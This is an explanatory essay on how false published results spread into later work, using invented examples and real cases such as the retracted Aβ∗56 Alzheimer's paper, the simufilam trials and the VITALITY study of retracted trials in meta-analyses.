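# How errors in unvalidated research spread into later work, and what faster AI research would change

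## How one result comes to rest on another

Error propagation in research is the spread of a false result into later work that uses it. Scientists cannot test for themselves everything they need to know. A biologist looks up which parts of a mouse's brain connect to which others, and a doctor reads the trials, or a summary of them, to learn whether a drug works. This usually goes well, but some published results are wrong, and other people can build on them for years before anyone shows the error.

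The usual reassurance that science corrects itself holds only if correction keeps pace with new errors, as Jason Hu (2026) pointed out in *When Errors Become Consensus*. Researchers validate published results by repeating a study with new data (replication), checking a proof, reanalysing the data, or trying to use the result to see whether it works. Hu, who directs research integrity engagement at the publisher Taylor & Francis, thinks correction no longer keeps pace. Paper mills, businesses that write and sell fake manuscripts, have grown, and AI systems can restate flawed claims at almost no cost. Hu cites evidence of that growth but no measurement comparing the two rates, so whether correction has fallen behind remains an open question. How far do errors spread before someone exposes them, and what happens if people and AI systems produce results much faster while validation stays as slow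 as it is now?

### Reliance and mention

A paper's reference list is a poor guide to which earlier results the paper depends on. Authors cite work to give background, to honour pioneers, to disagree, and sometimes because their argument depends on it. A later result *relies* on an earlier one if the later result would lose support if the earlier one were false, and a citation without reliance is a mere mention.

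Fu and Schneider (2020), in *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*, call a statement a keystone if its unreliability would threaten the argument for one of a paper's main findings. One of their test cases was a 2012 paper on Alzheimer's disease, which concluded that tau, a protein that clumps in patients' brains, spreads from neuron to neuron in mice. The argument required that the regions where the clumps turned up receive direct input from the region that made the protein. The mouse researchers did not establish this themselves but cited a 1988 study of the brain's wiring. That study serves as a premise, and an error in a premise carries over into the conclusion unless something else supports the same step.

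A paper can also draw its support second-hand. To justify their choice of a marker for damaged connections between neurons, the same researchers cited a study whose experiments did not involve that marker. The supporting statement was in that study's introduction, which summarised other papers. An error in one of those papers would carry over into the mouse paper, whose reference list does not include them.

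A meta-analysis uses earlier results as data. Researchers collect studies of the same question, take an estimate of the effect from each, and compute a weighted average, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. Several small trials that prove little separately may settle a question together. A false study also enters the average, and shifts it more if it carries more weight. Fu and Schneider therefore treat a meta-analysis as a linked argument, in which the conclusion comes from all the studies combined, so if any one is removed, someone has to re-examine the conclusion.

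Methods and tools pass on errors less consistently. In 2019, chemists reported that widely used scripts for working out molecular structures gave different answers on different computers, because operating systems sort files in different orders. One headline referred to errors in more than 100 studies. Fu and Schneider examined ten papers that the chemists had listed as affected. Six were safe, including two that had used only an earlier step of the procedure and one that had only mentioned it as a success. In the other four, the faulty script could have undermined a main finding, but only if the researchers had run it on an affected system, and none of the four papers stated whether they had. Ten papers are too few to give a rate for science as a whole, but they show that knowing a paper used a method is not enough to tell whether an error in the method affected its findings.

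A researcher may also choose a question because of an earlier result. Fu and Schneider do not count a study's rationale as part of its argument, and this seems right, because a good experiment is still good if a false report prompted it. The harm is that people spend money and years on a question that nobody would otherwise have picked.

Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, give some idea of how common these uses are. They labelled 1,969 citations in papers on the computer processing of language by purpose. About half (1,021) only gave background, and the researchers judged none of these essential to understanding the citing paper's contribution. They judged 98 percent of the 365 citations to data or methods used in the citing paper to be essential, but only 7 percent of the 98 citations that supplied motivation.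 They deliberately oversampled some rare kinds of citation, so these are not the field's true proportions, and "essential to understanding" is only a rough stand-in for reliance. Still, a citation count will overstate how much later work depends on a paper, probably by a lot.

### Six invented results

A dependency graph shows results as points, with arrows from each result to those that rely on it. The following small, invented example is about rust, a fungal disease of wheat.

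| Result | What it rests on | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| A. Spraying wheat with a soil bacterium cuts rust by 40 percent | A field trial | |
| B. Farmers who spray earn back the cost | A's 40 percent, the only estimate of the benefit | Falls |
| C. A regional subsidy for spraying would pay for itself | B | Falls with B |
| D. On average, spraying cuts rust by 25 percent | A meta-analysis of A and three other trials, equally weighted, which each found 20 percent | Drops to 20 percent |
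| E. The bacterium survives winter in the soil | Soil samples from A's fields and, separately, a survey of other farms | Stands on the survey |
| F. The bacterium releases a compound that kills rust spores in a dish | New laboratory measurements, which the team made because of A | Stands, but loses its motivation |

Suppose A reports made-up data. Arrows run from A to B, D and E, and from B to C. No arrow runs from A to F, even though F may well cite A in its first sentence. C cites B but not A, so anyone who checks only the papers that cite A will miss it.

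A result that "falls" loses its support, but it may still be true. Spraying might still pay at 20 percent, but someone has to redo the calculation. E is safe only if the survey is independent of the trial. If both teams identified the bacterium with the same faulty DNA test, E's two supports would fail together, a case of correlated errors. If the paper reporting F had also concluded that its compound explains the protection seen in the field, that conclusion would rest on A, but the measurements in the dish would not. Because results in the same paper can rest on different things, each point in the graph is a result, not a paper.

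Hardly anyone keeps such a graph for real research. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) observes that in software engineering, the only record of whether one claim extends, contradicts or depends on another is a phrase like "building on" in the text. There are a few recent exceptions. *EULER* (2026) describes an AI system for mathematical discovery. When a step fails, the system withdraws the conclusions that used it and keeps unrelated routes to the same goal, much as C falls and E stands in the example above. *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026), a cosmology paper produced entirely with the AI coding agent Claude Code, comes with a list of its claims, the evidence for each, and links to the other claims each depends on.

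The cosmology paper also describes a real counterpart of A. Many analyses assume the Planck satellite's value for the optical depth, which measures how much free electrons scattered the universe's oldest light on its way to us. According to the paper, a systematic error in that value would be a "single-point failure" for many of these analyses.

### Three ways of being wrong

The simplest case is honest error. In 2001 Chang and Roth published the structure of MsbA, a protein that pumps a fatty molecule out of bacteria, and the same laboratory later published further structures. The structures were badly wrong. Andrea Gawrylewski, writing in *The Scientist*, attributed the mistake to a software glitch. *Structures of ABC transporters*, a later review of the field, calls the work careless. The laboratory eventually retracted five papers.

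Chance produces false results even when researchers make no mistakes. In many fields, a result counts as positive if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect, so about one in twenty tests of a false idea comes out positive. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect a true effect 80 percent of the time. They get 80 correct positives and 45 false ones (5 percent of 900). If all 1,000 results are published, 65 are wrong (the 45 false positives and 20 missed effects). If journals publish only the positives, 45 of 125 are wrong, or 36 percent.

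This preference for positive results, called publication bias, distorts the published record even when no one acts dishonestly. The failed attempts that would have made readers suspicious go unpublished, so a meta-analysis of the published studies averages only the positive ones.

Fabrication is the deliberate invention or alteration of data. Its share of the problem is hard to judge from retractions, the formal notices by which journals tell readers to stop relying on a paper. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, attributed 67.4 percent of 2,047 biomedical retractions to misconduct, which included plagiarism and duplicate publication, and 21.3 percent to error. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) gives a different breakdown for about 12,700 retracted papers matched in a text collection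 for training AI models. The notices cited errors or unreliable results in 27 percent of cases, paper mills or manipulated peer review in 22 percent, and falsified or fabricated data in only 7 percent.

The two sets of figures cover different papers and use different categories, and many retraction notices give several reasons or almost none. More importantly, neither set measures how many results are false, because a plagiarised result may be true and journals seldom retract a false positive from a properly run study.

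### How errors come to light

Failed replication is the best-known route, but it can mislead, like any other evidence. In December 2012 Narayan and co-workers reported in *Nature* that blocking a protein called SIRT2 prevents one form of cell death. Several groups could not reproduce this, and the paper was retracted in February 2014. Van der Vet and Nijveen (2016) followed the case in *Propagation of errors in citation networks* and note that two later papers, by researchers unconnected with either side, suggested that the original finding might be right after all.

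The errors in the MsbA structures were discovered differently. In 2006 Dawson and Locher published the structure of a related protein, and the MsbA structures did not match it. In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) then used reanalysis, which means going back over a study's own data and methods, to help explain how the methods had produced such wrong structures. Reanalysis can also expose an error in the first place, provided that the original researchers have shared their data.

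Forensic checks look for traces of manipulation, such as the same photograph under two labels or an average that no set of whole-number answers could produce. They take little work because they need no new experiment, but they cannot detect a false positive that came from honest data. In mathematics, checking the proof is the equivalent of replication, either by reading it or by writing it in a formal language that a computer verifies step by step. Some errors surface only when a result fails in use. The chemists who found the fault in the structure scripts, for example, were trying to identify new compounds from a cyanobacterium.

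### Exposure, retraction and repair

The detection delay is the time between a flawed result's publication and the public exposure of its flaw. During that time, other researchers have no particular reason to avoid relying on the result. If a field doubles its output and the delay stays the same, roughly twice as many new results could depend on the flawed one.

A paper is not automatically retracted when its errors are exposed. In December 2010 *Science* published a paper on a bacterium that supposedly used arsenic in place of phosphorus. Critics published technical objections in 2011, and two replication attempts failed in 2012, but *Science* did not retract the paper until July 2025. *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the editors did not retract it in 2012 because they then reserved retraction mainly for manipulated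 data and for problems that authors themselves reported. The editors have never alleged misconduct, and most of the authors objected to the retraction and stand by their data. About thirteen years of the delay were therefore due to the journal's rules much more than to any gap in what specialists knew.

The available statistics are hard to interpret because nearly all of them measure the time from publication to retraction. Oppenlaender (2026) analysed 46,087 retractions in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* and found that median times by publisher ranged from 41 days at the engineering publisher IEEE to 4.3 years at PLoS. The average across the 15,461 retracted articles in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) is about two and a half years.

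*Retractions in Rheumatology* (2026) reports that retraction took a median of 18 months for misconduct and 13 for honest error, as one might expect when someone is hiding the problem. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* (2025) reports the opposite order, with an average of 1.4 years for misconduct and 2.3 for honest error, largely because publishers withdrew recent papers in bulk in 2023. For papers with real flaws, these figures probably overstate how long detection took, because the flaws are usually exposed before the paper is retracted. The figures also leave out flawed papers that journals have not retracted, which may take the longest to find.

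When a paper is retracted, often nobody in particular is responsible for correcting the work that relied on it. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) reports that problematic citations of retracted papers lasted a median of 3.68 years there, even though anyone can fix a sentence on Wikipedia in a minute. A journal article is much harder to change. In the wheat example, the journal might retract A within weeks of its exposure, and a diligent editor might write to the teams behind B, D and E, but nobody would think of writing to the team behind C.

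## The amyloid-beta star 56 affair in Alzheimer's research

In the wheat example, it is easy to tell which results depend on A. Alzheimer's researchers faced the same question about a real paper in 2022, when evidence emerged that someone had manipulated images in a study *Nature* had published in 2006, and they could not agree on the answer. Some thought the paper had misdirected the field for sixteen years. Others, including people who had tried and failed to confirm its findings, thought it had hardly mattered.

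### The protein and the rats

In 1906 Alois Alzheimer linked the disease to deposits in the brain. In 1984 researchers found that one kind of deposit, called plaques, is made mainly of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta (Aβ). In 1991 researchers traced some inherited cases to mutations in the gene for the larger protein that Aβ comes from. The amyloid hypothesis holds that a build-up of Aβ starts the disease and that the rest of the damage follows. If so, a drug that prevents or clears the build-up should help.

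The amount of plaque in a brain is a poor guide to how demented the person was, which counted against the hypothesis. Many researchers therefore began to suspect oligomers, small clusters of Aβ molecules that stay dissolved instead of settling into plaques. By the early 2000s they had evidence that oligomers disrupt communication between neurons, but nobody had proved that any particular oligomer caused memory loss, according to *Blots on a field?*, an investigation for *Science* (Piller, 2022).

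Lesné, Koh and colleagues (2006), in *A specific amyloid-β protein assembly in the brain impairs memory*, reported finding a cluster of amyloid-beta (Aβ) that impairs memory. Sylvain Lesné was a young researcher in Karen Ashe's laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which used mice that carry a human gene variant linked to Alzheimer's. These mice remember normally until they are about six months old and then start to forget, but they have no abundant plaques until after fourteen months, so something other than plaques had to explain the early forgetting. The cluster the team reported was soluble, appeared when the forgetting began, and had a mass of 56 kilodaltons, about that of twelve Aβ molecules. They named it Aβ∗56, pronounced "amyloid beta star 56".

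The evidence that amyloid-beta star 56 existed came largely from western blots. To make one, a researcher pulls a mixture of proteins through a gel with an electric current, and small proteins travel further than large ones. Antibodies then mark the protein of interest, which shows up as a band. The band's position shows the protein's size, and its darkness roughly shows how much of it there is.

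A band that darkens as memory declines shows only a correlation, so the team purified Aβ∗56 from the brains of mice with memory loss and injected it into healthy young rats. The rats had already learned where to find a hidden platform in a water maze, and after the injection they became much worse at remembering where it was.

Lesné did the biochemistry, including the purification, while Ming Teng Koh and Michela Gallagher ran the rat experiments. Even if the rat measurements were accurate, they could support the paper's conclusion only if the rats had been injected with Aβ∗56, and everyone depended on Lesné's purification for that.

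A commentary in *Nature* called the molecule "a star suspect", and within two weeks Ashe won a major neuroscience prize, partly for this line of research. By 2022, about 2,300 scholarly articles had cited the paper. According to Piller, only four reports of basic Alzheimer's research published since 2006 had been cited more often.

### Sixteen years to exposure

Other laboratories soon looked for Aβ∗56. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, a leading advocate of the view that oligomers are toxic, reported in two papers in 2008 that he could not find it in human tissue or fluids. Most of those who failed published nothing. Their accounts appeared only in 2022, in the comments under Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ∗56, Accused of Image Manipulation*. Dominic Walsh, who had worked with Selkoe, recalled that his group got detailed protocols from Ashe and held conference calls to work out what it was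 doing wrong, but eventually gave up. A group at the Uniformed Services University had tried for about a year. Someone at University College London remembered hearing at conferences that people could not reproduce the result.

These failures did not settle the matter, because oligomers change form easily and a laboratory that cannot find one may have prepared its samples differently. Ashe has argued that Aβ∗56 is hard to find for this sort of reason. The failures could still have made people look harder at the original images, and there were some early chances to do so. Denis Vivien, who supervised Lesné in France before the move to Minnesota, told Piller that he had withdrawn a joint manuscript because other students could not replicate findings from Lesné's images. In 2013 anonymous commenters on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss possible flaws in published papers, questioned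 images in another of Lesné's papers, as Desai (2024) notes in *Alzheimer Disease research and Aβ∗56*.

Matthew Schrag, a neurologist at Vanderbilt University, finally followed this up while investigating the research behind an experimental drug called simufilam. In December 2021 he searched PubPeer for "Alzheimer's", came across complaints about Lesné's blots, and eventually reached the *Nature* paper.

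To check for copying, Schrag took two sets of bands that looked suspiciously alike, matched their contrast, coloured one red and the other green, and laid one over the other. Identical areas turned yellow. Schrag then calculated how closely the two sets matched, on a scale where 1 means identical. One pair in the *Nature* paper scored 0.98, far higher than separate proteins should produce by chance. That pair supposedly showed proteins other than Aβ∗56, but a copied band anywhere in a figure is a reason to distrust the rest of it.

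In January 2022 Schrag took these concerns to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded much of the work. In May the NIH awarded Lesné a new grant of up to five years. Piller spent six months on the story and asked two image analysts and several Alzheimer's researchers to review Schrag's findings, with which they broadly agreed. Schrag and one of the analysts, Elisabeth Bik, identified more than 20 suspect papers by Lesné, ten of them about Aβ∗56. Schrag did not claim to have proved fraud, which would have required the original, uncropped images.

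Ashe posted parts of a few original images on PubPeer. They lacked the cut marks that Schrag had seen in the published versions, so the marks may have been harmless effects of image processing. But Schrag and Selkoe thought the originals made things worse, because they still contained bands that someone had apparently copied from nearby.

*Nature* warned readers in July 2022 to use the results with caution, and retracted the paper on 24 June 2024. *Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites signs of splicing, duplication and "the use of an eraser tool", and says the data cannot be verified from the surviving records. Lesné objected to the retraction. In *University of Minnesota retracts pioneering studies in stem cells, Alzheimer's disease* (Olson, 2024), Ashe said she wanted to publish a correction and agreed to retract only when the editors refused. By then the paper had more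 than 2,500 citations, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Detours in the labyrinth of Alzheimer's disease*.

The university said it had found no evidence of misconduct in the *Nature* paper. It did find "data integrity concerns" in four other papers that Lesné co-authored, and recommended that journals retract them where appropriate. Lesné resigned effective 1 March 2025, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Alzheimer's researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025). The resignation came without explanation, and Lesné did not respond to reporters.

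The problems with the images therefore took about sixteen years to detect, though the first published sign that others could not find the molecule appeared after only two. Researchers could have heard the doubts at the right conferences long before 2022, but a newcomer who read only the journals might well have missed them.

### How much rested on it

Thomas Südhof, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, told Piller that the obvious damage was "wasted NIH funding and wasted thinking in the field", because people had used the results as a starting point for their own experiments. He also thought the paper had given the amyloid hypothesis an important boost when doubts about it were growing. Donna Wilcock, an Alzheimer's researcher at the University of Kentucky, said that it led many others to look for heavier oligomers. Piller reported that annual NIH support for studies labelled "amyloid, oligomer,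 and Alzheimer's" rose from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021.

Selkoe and Jeffrey Cummings, in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, replied that the *Science* article "overstates and distorts" the paper's effect. They argued that by 2008 the field had found it could not replicate the result and had moved on, that the amyloid hypothesis rests on a large body of other work, and that no drug in development targeted Aβ∗56. Both had reasons to defend amyloid research, since Selkoe was a director of a company working on amyloid drugs and Cummings had consulted for dozens of firms. But Karl Herrup, a fierce critic of the amyloid hypothesis, agreed with them about the paper, which makes their view somewhat more credible. He told Spichak (2022), in *Hyperbole, Misinfo*, that *Science* was making a mountain out of a molehill. Herrup thinks the NIH has wasted money on amyloid but does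 not blame Lesné for it.

The history of drug development supports the defenders. Lecanemab, an antibody that modestly slowed patients' decline in a trial and won full US approval in 2023, came from a laboratory in Uppsala. Researchers there published work in 2001 on a rare mutation that makes Aβ form large soluble clusters, and set out to make an antibody against such clusters. They wrote on Alzforum that when they read the 2006 claim of a single toxic oligomer, they found it highly unlikely. Acumen Pharmaceuticals developed its antibody ACU193 from a laboratory-made mixture of oligomers that its founders had described in 1998. Several of the costly failures that people associate with the amyloid hypothesis involved drugs aimed at single Aβ molecules or at plaques, so Aβ∗56 could not have been the reason for them.

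In 2022 Ashe called it "simply untrue" that the 2006 paper had ignited or fuelled the pursuit of drugs against Aβ. Yet in 2024 Liu, Lapcinski and colleagues, with Ashe as senior author, wrote in *Aβ∗56 is a stable oligomer that impairs memory function in mice* that the discovery "spurred the development of new, oligomer-specific, therapeutic antibodies". The origins of lecanemab and ACU193 fit the 2022 statement better, and the 2024 one may be only the kind of thing scientists write in introductions.

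The grant figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers every project with those three labels, including work on oligomers unrelated to Aβ∗56, and total NIH spending on Alzheimer's also rose steeply in those years. Attributing the increase to one paper would require reading the grant applications to see which projects depended on Aβ∗56 being real. Lesné's own grants for work on the molecule clearly did, but nobody has shown this for most of the $287 million.

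Later experiments that did not depend on the Minnesota work also supported the general idea that oligomers are toxic. Kittelberger, Piazza and colleagues (2012), in *Natural Amyloid-Beta Oligomers Acutely Impair the Formation of a Contextual Fear Memory*, injected mice with Aβ from cultured cells, in clusters of no more than four molecules. The injections impaired the mice's memory of a place where they had received shocks. A group in Düsseldorf bred mice that make only pairs of Aβ molecules, and these mice also had memory problems. Some researchers doubt that such experiments have much to do with the human disease, where damage builds up over decades. If they are right, the whole approach is flawed, whether or not Lesné's images were genuine.

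Some studies did rely on the finding. Liu and colleagues list several by other groups that measured Aβ∗56 and drew conclusions from it. In one, a strain of mice with many plaques but no Aβ∗56 had normal memory, which seemed to show that Aβ∗56 mattered more than plaques. In another, people with Alzheimer's had nearly three times as much Aβ∗56 in their nasal fluid as healthy people. If the band at 56 kilodaltons is something else, those interpretations lose their basis, though the measurements may still be valid. *Alzheimer's Paper Retracted* (Lifeboat Foundation, 2025) reports that *Science Signaling* has since retracted a 2017 paper, co-authored by Lesné, that linked Aβ∗56 to changes in tau, the other protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's.

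At least part of what Südhof meant by wasted effort will not show up in a list of papers that cite Lesné. Walsh's group and the team at the Uniformed Services University spent months looking for Aβ∗56 and published little or nothing about it. The Düsseldorf researchers complained that peer reviewers had repeatedly asked them to demonstrate Aβ∗56 in their samples, which they never managed to do.

Südhof's claim about wasted *thinking* is harder to test. A result can make people more confident in a theory even if no later paper relies on it, and that confidence may affect which grant applications are funded. Grace Stutzmann, who studies Alzheimer's at Rosalind Franklin University, argued that false support for the amyloid hypothesis makes it harder to fund alternatives. That is plausible, but the hypothesis already dominated the field in 2006, mainly because of genetic evidence, and Mathias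 Jucker of the University of Tübingen thinks the field would have developed no differently without Lesné's work. The evidence on drugs makes Jucker's view more likely, though it can't be tested directly.

### What the citations counted

Selkoe had cited the 2006 paper at least 13 times by 2022, despite having reported in 2008 that he could not find Aβ∗56. Counting those citations would overstate the paper's influence on his work, because his case for toxic oligomers rested on other experiments and would have been almost as strong if Aβ∗56 had never existed.

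Reviews of the field also vary in how much they rely on the result. *Alzheimer's disease: synaptic dysfunction and Aβ*, from 2009, describes the rat experiment respectfully but notes that the same mice have other problems, including poor performance on a fear test, long before Aβ∗56 appears. It concludes that Aβ∗56 and a similar cluster are unlikely to be the only harmful forms. The review treats the result as true but relies on it only to a limited extent, because it has other evidence for its main point. *The Toxicity and Polymorphism of β-Amyloid Oligomers*, from 2020, gives Aβ∗56 its own section, presents its toxicity as generally accepted, and explains how it harms neurons. Without the retracted result, much of that section would have to be removed. *Blood-based biomarkers and early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease*, published in January 2026, eighteen months after the retraction, only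 includes Aβ∗56 in a list of the larger forms of Aβ, and the name could be deleted without changing anything else.

Rudolph Tanzi of Harvard suspects that people cited the paper so often mostly because it appeared in a famous journal. Someone would have to read the 2,300 citing articles to find out how many relied on it, because the total alone doesn't show this.

The 2020 review is also evidence against the claim that the field had corrected itself by 2008. Specialists may have stopped believing in Aβ∗56, but twelve years later the review still described its toxicity as the general view, and *Nature* had put no warning on the original paper.

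### Ashe's defence of the finding

Ashe has continued to maintain that Aβ∗56 exists, and a retraction for manipulated images does not show that it doesn't. Liu and colleagues tried to repeat the work with better-defined antibodies. They found a band at 56 kilodaltons in none of the youngest mice, 30 percent of those aged 6 to 11 months, 70 percent of those aged 12 to 17 months, and all of the oldest. They also separated the proteins by size without detergent, to check whether the detergent in the blots had created the cluster. Injecting the purified material into healthy mice impaired their memory. In *Amyloid‐ß oligomer Aß∗56 is associated with Alzheimer's dementia independently of amyloid pathology* (2025), Liu, Lapcinski and Ashe then examined brain tissue from about 60 elderly people. They reported more Aβ∗56 in those who had died with Alzheimer's dementia than in those with normal or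 mildly impaired thinking.

The two studies are real evidence, and Lesné is not an author of either. But they come from the same laboratory as the original claim, and that laboratory has been wrong about Aβ∗56 before. In 2013 it reported finding the molecule in human spinal fluid, and Ashe told Landhuis, in *Aβ∗56 Found in Human CSF, Correlates With Tau?*, "I'm very convinced that what we're looking at is Aβ." In 2019 the group published evidence that the bands it had detected might have come from fragments of a different part of the parent protein. In another paper that year, it warned that common laboratory reagents can produce misleading bands.

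The new results also make the earlier failures to detect Aβ∗56 harder to explain. In 2022 Ashe described it as metastable and "frustratingly elusive", while Liu and colleagues stress its "unusual stability", which lets it survive boiling and strong detergent. Both descriptions could be true, especially if many of the mice lack the molecule. But other groups using the new protocol should be able to detect a cluster this stable, and a few independent successes would support Ashe's case more than further papers from Minnesota.

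### Simufilam and the Masliah papers

Schrag had come to PubPeer because of simufilam, a drug developed by Cassava Sciences. The company claimed that a protein called filamin A takes on the wrong shape in Alzheimer's and causes dementia, and that simufilam restores the protein's shape and function. Much of the evidence came from Hoau-Yan Wang of the City University of New York, who had collaborated with the company for 15 years. If that evidence is false, there is very little left to suggest that the drug should work, whereas the amyloid hypothesis would still have genetic evidence to support it even if every paper on Aβ∗56 were discarded.

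In August 2021 Schrag sent the NIH reports on 34 papers by scientists connected with Cassava, describing possibly manipulated images and suspect numbers. A lawyer for two investors who stood to profit if Cassava's shares fell had paid Schrag $18,000 for work on a petition to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The petition asked the agency to pause two phase 3 trials with more than 1,800 planned participants. Phase 3 trials are large and normally decide whether a drug gets approval. The FDA declined in February 2022, saying a petition was the wrong way to intervene. By July journals had retracted seven of the papers, though the editor of the most-cited one, which had more than 1,500 citations, could not corroborate the complaints about it. Cassava denied any misconduct.

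Earlier clinical results were not much of an independent check, because Wang's laboratory had also analysed patient samples from one of Cassava's smaller trials. In September 2024 Cassava agreed to pay $40 million, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had misled investors about that trial. Two months later it announced that simufilam had done no better than a placebo in the first phase 3 trial. The second failed in March 2025.

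Most Alzheimer's drugs fail, including those backed by sound laboratory work, so the failed trials do not prove the papers false. They do show where relying on such papers can do harm. Although Aβ∗56 was widely cited, Selkoe and Cummings could say that no patient had entered a trial because of it. Nearly two thousand people entered the simufilam trials, and the scientific case for the drug depended heavily on a small, closely connected group of researchers.

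The drug programmes linked to Eliezer Masliah fall somewhere in between. Masliah led the neuroscience division of the National Institute on Aging, the main US funder of Alzheimer's research. In September 2024 the NIH announced it had found that Masliah committed research misconduct by reusing and relabelling images in two papers. The same day, Piller reported in *Science* that Schrag and other investigators had found suspect images in 132 of Masliah's papers on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

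Prasinezumab, one of the drugs connected with this work, is an antibody against alpha-synuclein, a protein that forms clumps in the brains of people with Parkinson's. The case for targeting alpha-synuclein does not depend on Masliah's work, because mutations in the protein's gene cause some inherited forms of the disease. The expectation that an antibody would help depended more on his work, since he had co-authored mouse experiments that supported it. In a trial of 316 patients, published in 2022, prasinezumab did no better than a placebo on the main measure, and a second trial narrowly missed its goal in 2024. Roche nevertheless decided in 2025 to proceed to phase 3, citing signs of benefit in patients. That decision rests mainly on the clinical data, so the mouse papers now matter less to the case for the drug than they did when patients first received it.

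## Retracted clinical trials in meta-analyses and treatment guidelines

The effect of a retracted clinical trial is easier to measure than that of the 2006 Alzheimer's paper, because nobody can rerun sixteen years of research without that paper. Doctors who want to know whether a treatment works often turn to a systematic review, which gathers all the trials on a question by a stated method. Many reviews average the trials' results in a meta-analysis. If a journal later retracts one of the trials, anyone with the published figures can remove it and recalculate the average.

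### Taking one trial out of an average

Suppose four trials have tested a drug that is meant to prevent deaths after surgery. The numbers are invented.

| Trial | Fewer deaths per 100 patients | Standard error | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 40% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| C | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| D | −1 (one more death) | 4 | 10% |

A trial's standard error measures how far chance is likely to have shifted its result. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so A and B each count four times as much as C or D. The weighted average is 3.8 fewer deaths per 100 patients, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from 1.3 to 6.3. The interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant.

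Now a journal retracts A because its data were made up. The average of the other three is 1.0, with an interval from −2.2 to 4.2. The drug might still help a little, but the evidence no longer rules out that it has no effect or does harm.

The shift equals A's share of the weight times the gap between A and the average of the other trials, which here is 0.4 × 7, or 2.8. This is why small meta-analyses are affected most. If there were 24 other trials as precise as B, again averaging 1.0, A would have 4 percent of the weight. Removing it would move the average from 1.28 to 1.0, and the result would be significant either way.

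Removing a trial also removes data, which widens the interval even if the trial agreed with the rest. If all four trials had found exactly 3 fewer deaths, the average without A would still be 3, but the interval would widen from 0.5–5.5 to −0.2–6.2. Because it would then include zero, the result would no longer be significant. A change in significance therefore doesn't prove that the retracted trial had misled anyone.

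### The VITALITY study

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, known as the VITALITY study, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for thousands of real meta-analyses. They started with 1,330 randomised trials that journals had retracted a median of 21.3 months after publication. They searched the trials' 82,398 citations for systematic reviews that had included a retracted trial in a meta-analysis, and found 847. Only 312 of the trials appeared in any of these reviews.

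A review usually contains several meta-analyses, one for each outcome or group of patients. The 847 reviews contained 4,095 meta-analyses suitable for recalculation. The team first tried to reproduce each published result from the reported data and succeeded for 3,902. They then repeated the calculation without the retracted trials.

| What changed without the retracted trials | Meta-analyses, of 3,902 | Adjusted share |
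|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 392 | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% |
| Both | 218 | 3.9% |
| Either | 866 | 20.6% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 659 | 15.7% |

Many of the meta-analyses share a retracted trial or come from the same review, so they are not independent. The adjusted shares account for this and are a little lower than simple division would give.

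About four in five meta-analyses therefore kept both their direction and their significance. Typically, one trial in six had been retracted, and the others were enough to keep the result roughly the same. The odds of a change in direction were about 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses of 10 trials as for those of 20 or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6 percent against 8.0 percent). Fewer trials report harms, and harms are usually rarer, so the averages are less stable.

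The 3.9 percent may consist mostly of meta-analyses that were left with no trials, rather than treatments that went from helpful to harmful. Journals had retracted every trial in 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, and Xu and colleagues appear to have counted these as changes in both direction and significance. If so, they probably make up most of the 218. Losing all the evidence is bad for a doctor who relied on it, but it doesn't show that the treatment does the opposite of what the review concluded.

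It is also unclear how much of the change came from false data. Xu and colleagues separated the meta-analyses whose retracted trials had data problems from those whose trials were retracted for other reasons. Removing the retracted trials changed the direction of the result in 8.5 percent of the first group and 8.0 percent of the second, and changed its statistical significance in 15.7 and 16.0 percent. The rates may be similar because many trials in the second group also had bad data that nobody mentioned in the retraction notices, or because removing any trial from a small meta-analysis often changes the result. Removing sound trials of similar size for comparison would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but the study did not do this.

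A smaller study found similar results in leading medical journals. CRESS, a French epidemiology research centre, reports that its researchers recalculated 166 meta-analyses from 50 reviews in 25 of these journals. Statistical significance changed in 11 percent of the meta-analyses, and 96 percent of the new estimates stayed within the original confidence intervals. But the researchers judged that in 14 percent of the reviews, the findings in the abstract would have changed in a way that matters to patients.

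### From reviews to guidelines

Medical societies and health agencies publish clinical guidelines that recommend treatments, often based on systematic reviews. Xu and colleagues looked for guidelines that had used the most distorted reviews, the 68 that contained the 218 meta-analyses above. They found 157, including consensus and position statements. Most came from national or international medical associations.

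They say that a retracted trial affects about three reviews on average, and each review almost three guidelines. The first average covers only the 312 trials that appeared in a meta-analysis. Across all 1,330 retracted trials, the average is about 0.6 reviews. The second average covers only the 68 distorted reviews, and 157 guidelines divided by 68 reviews is about 2.3 rather than almost three.

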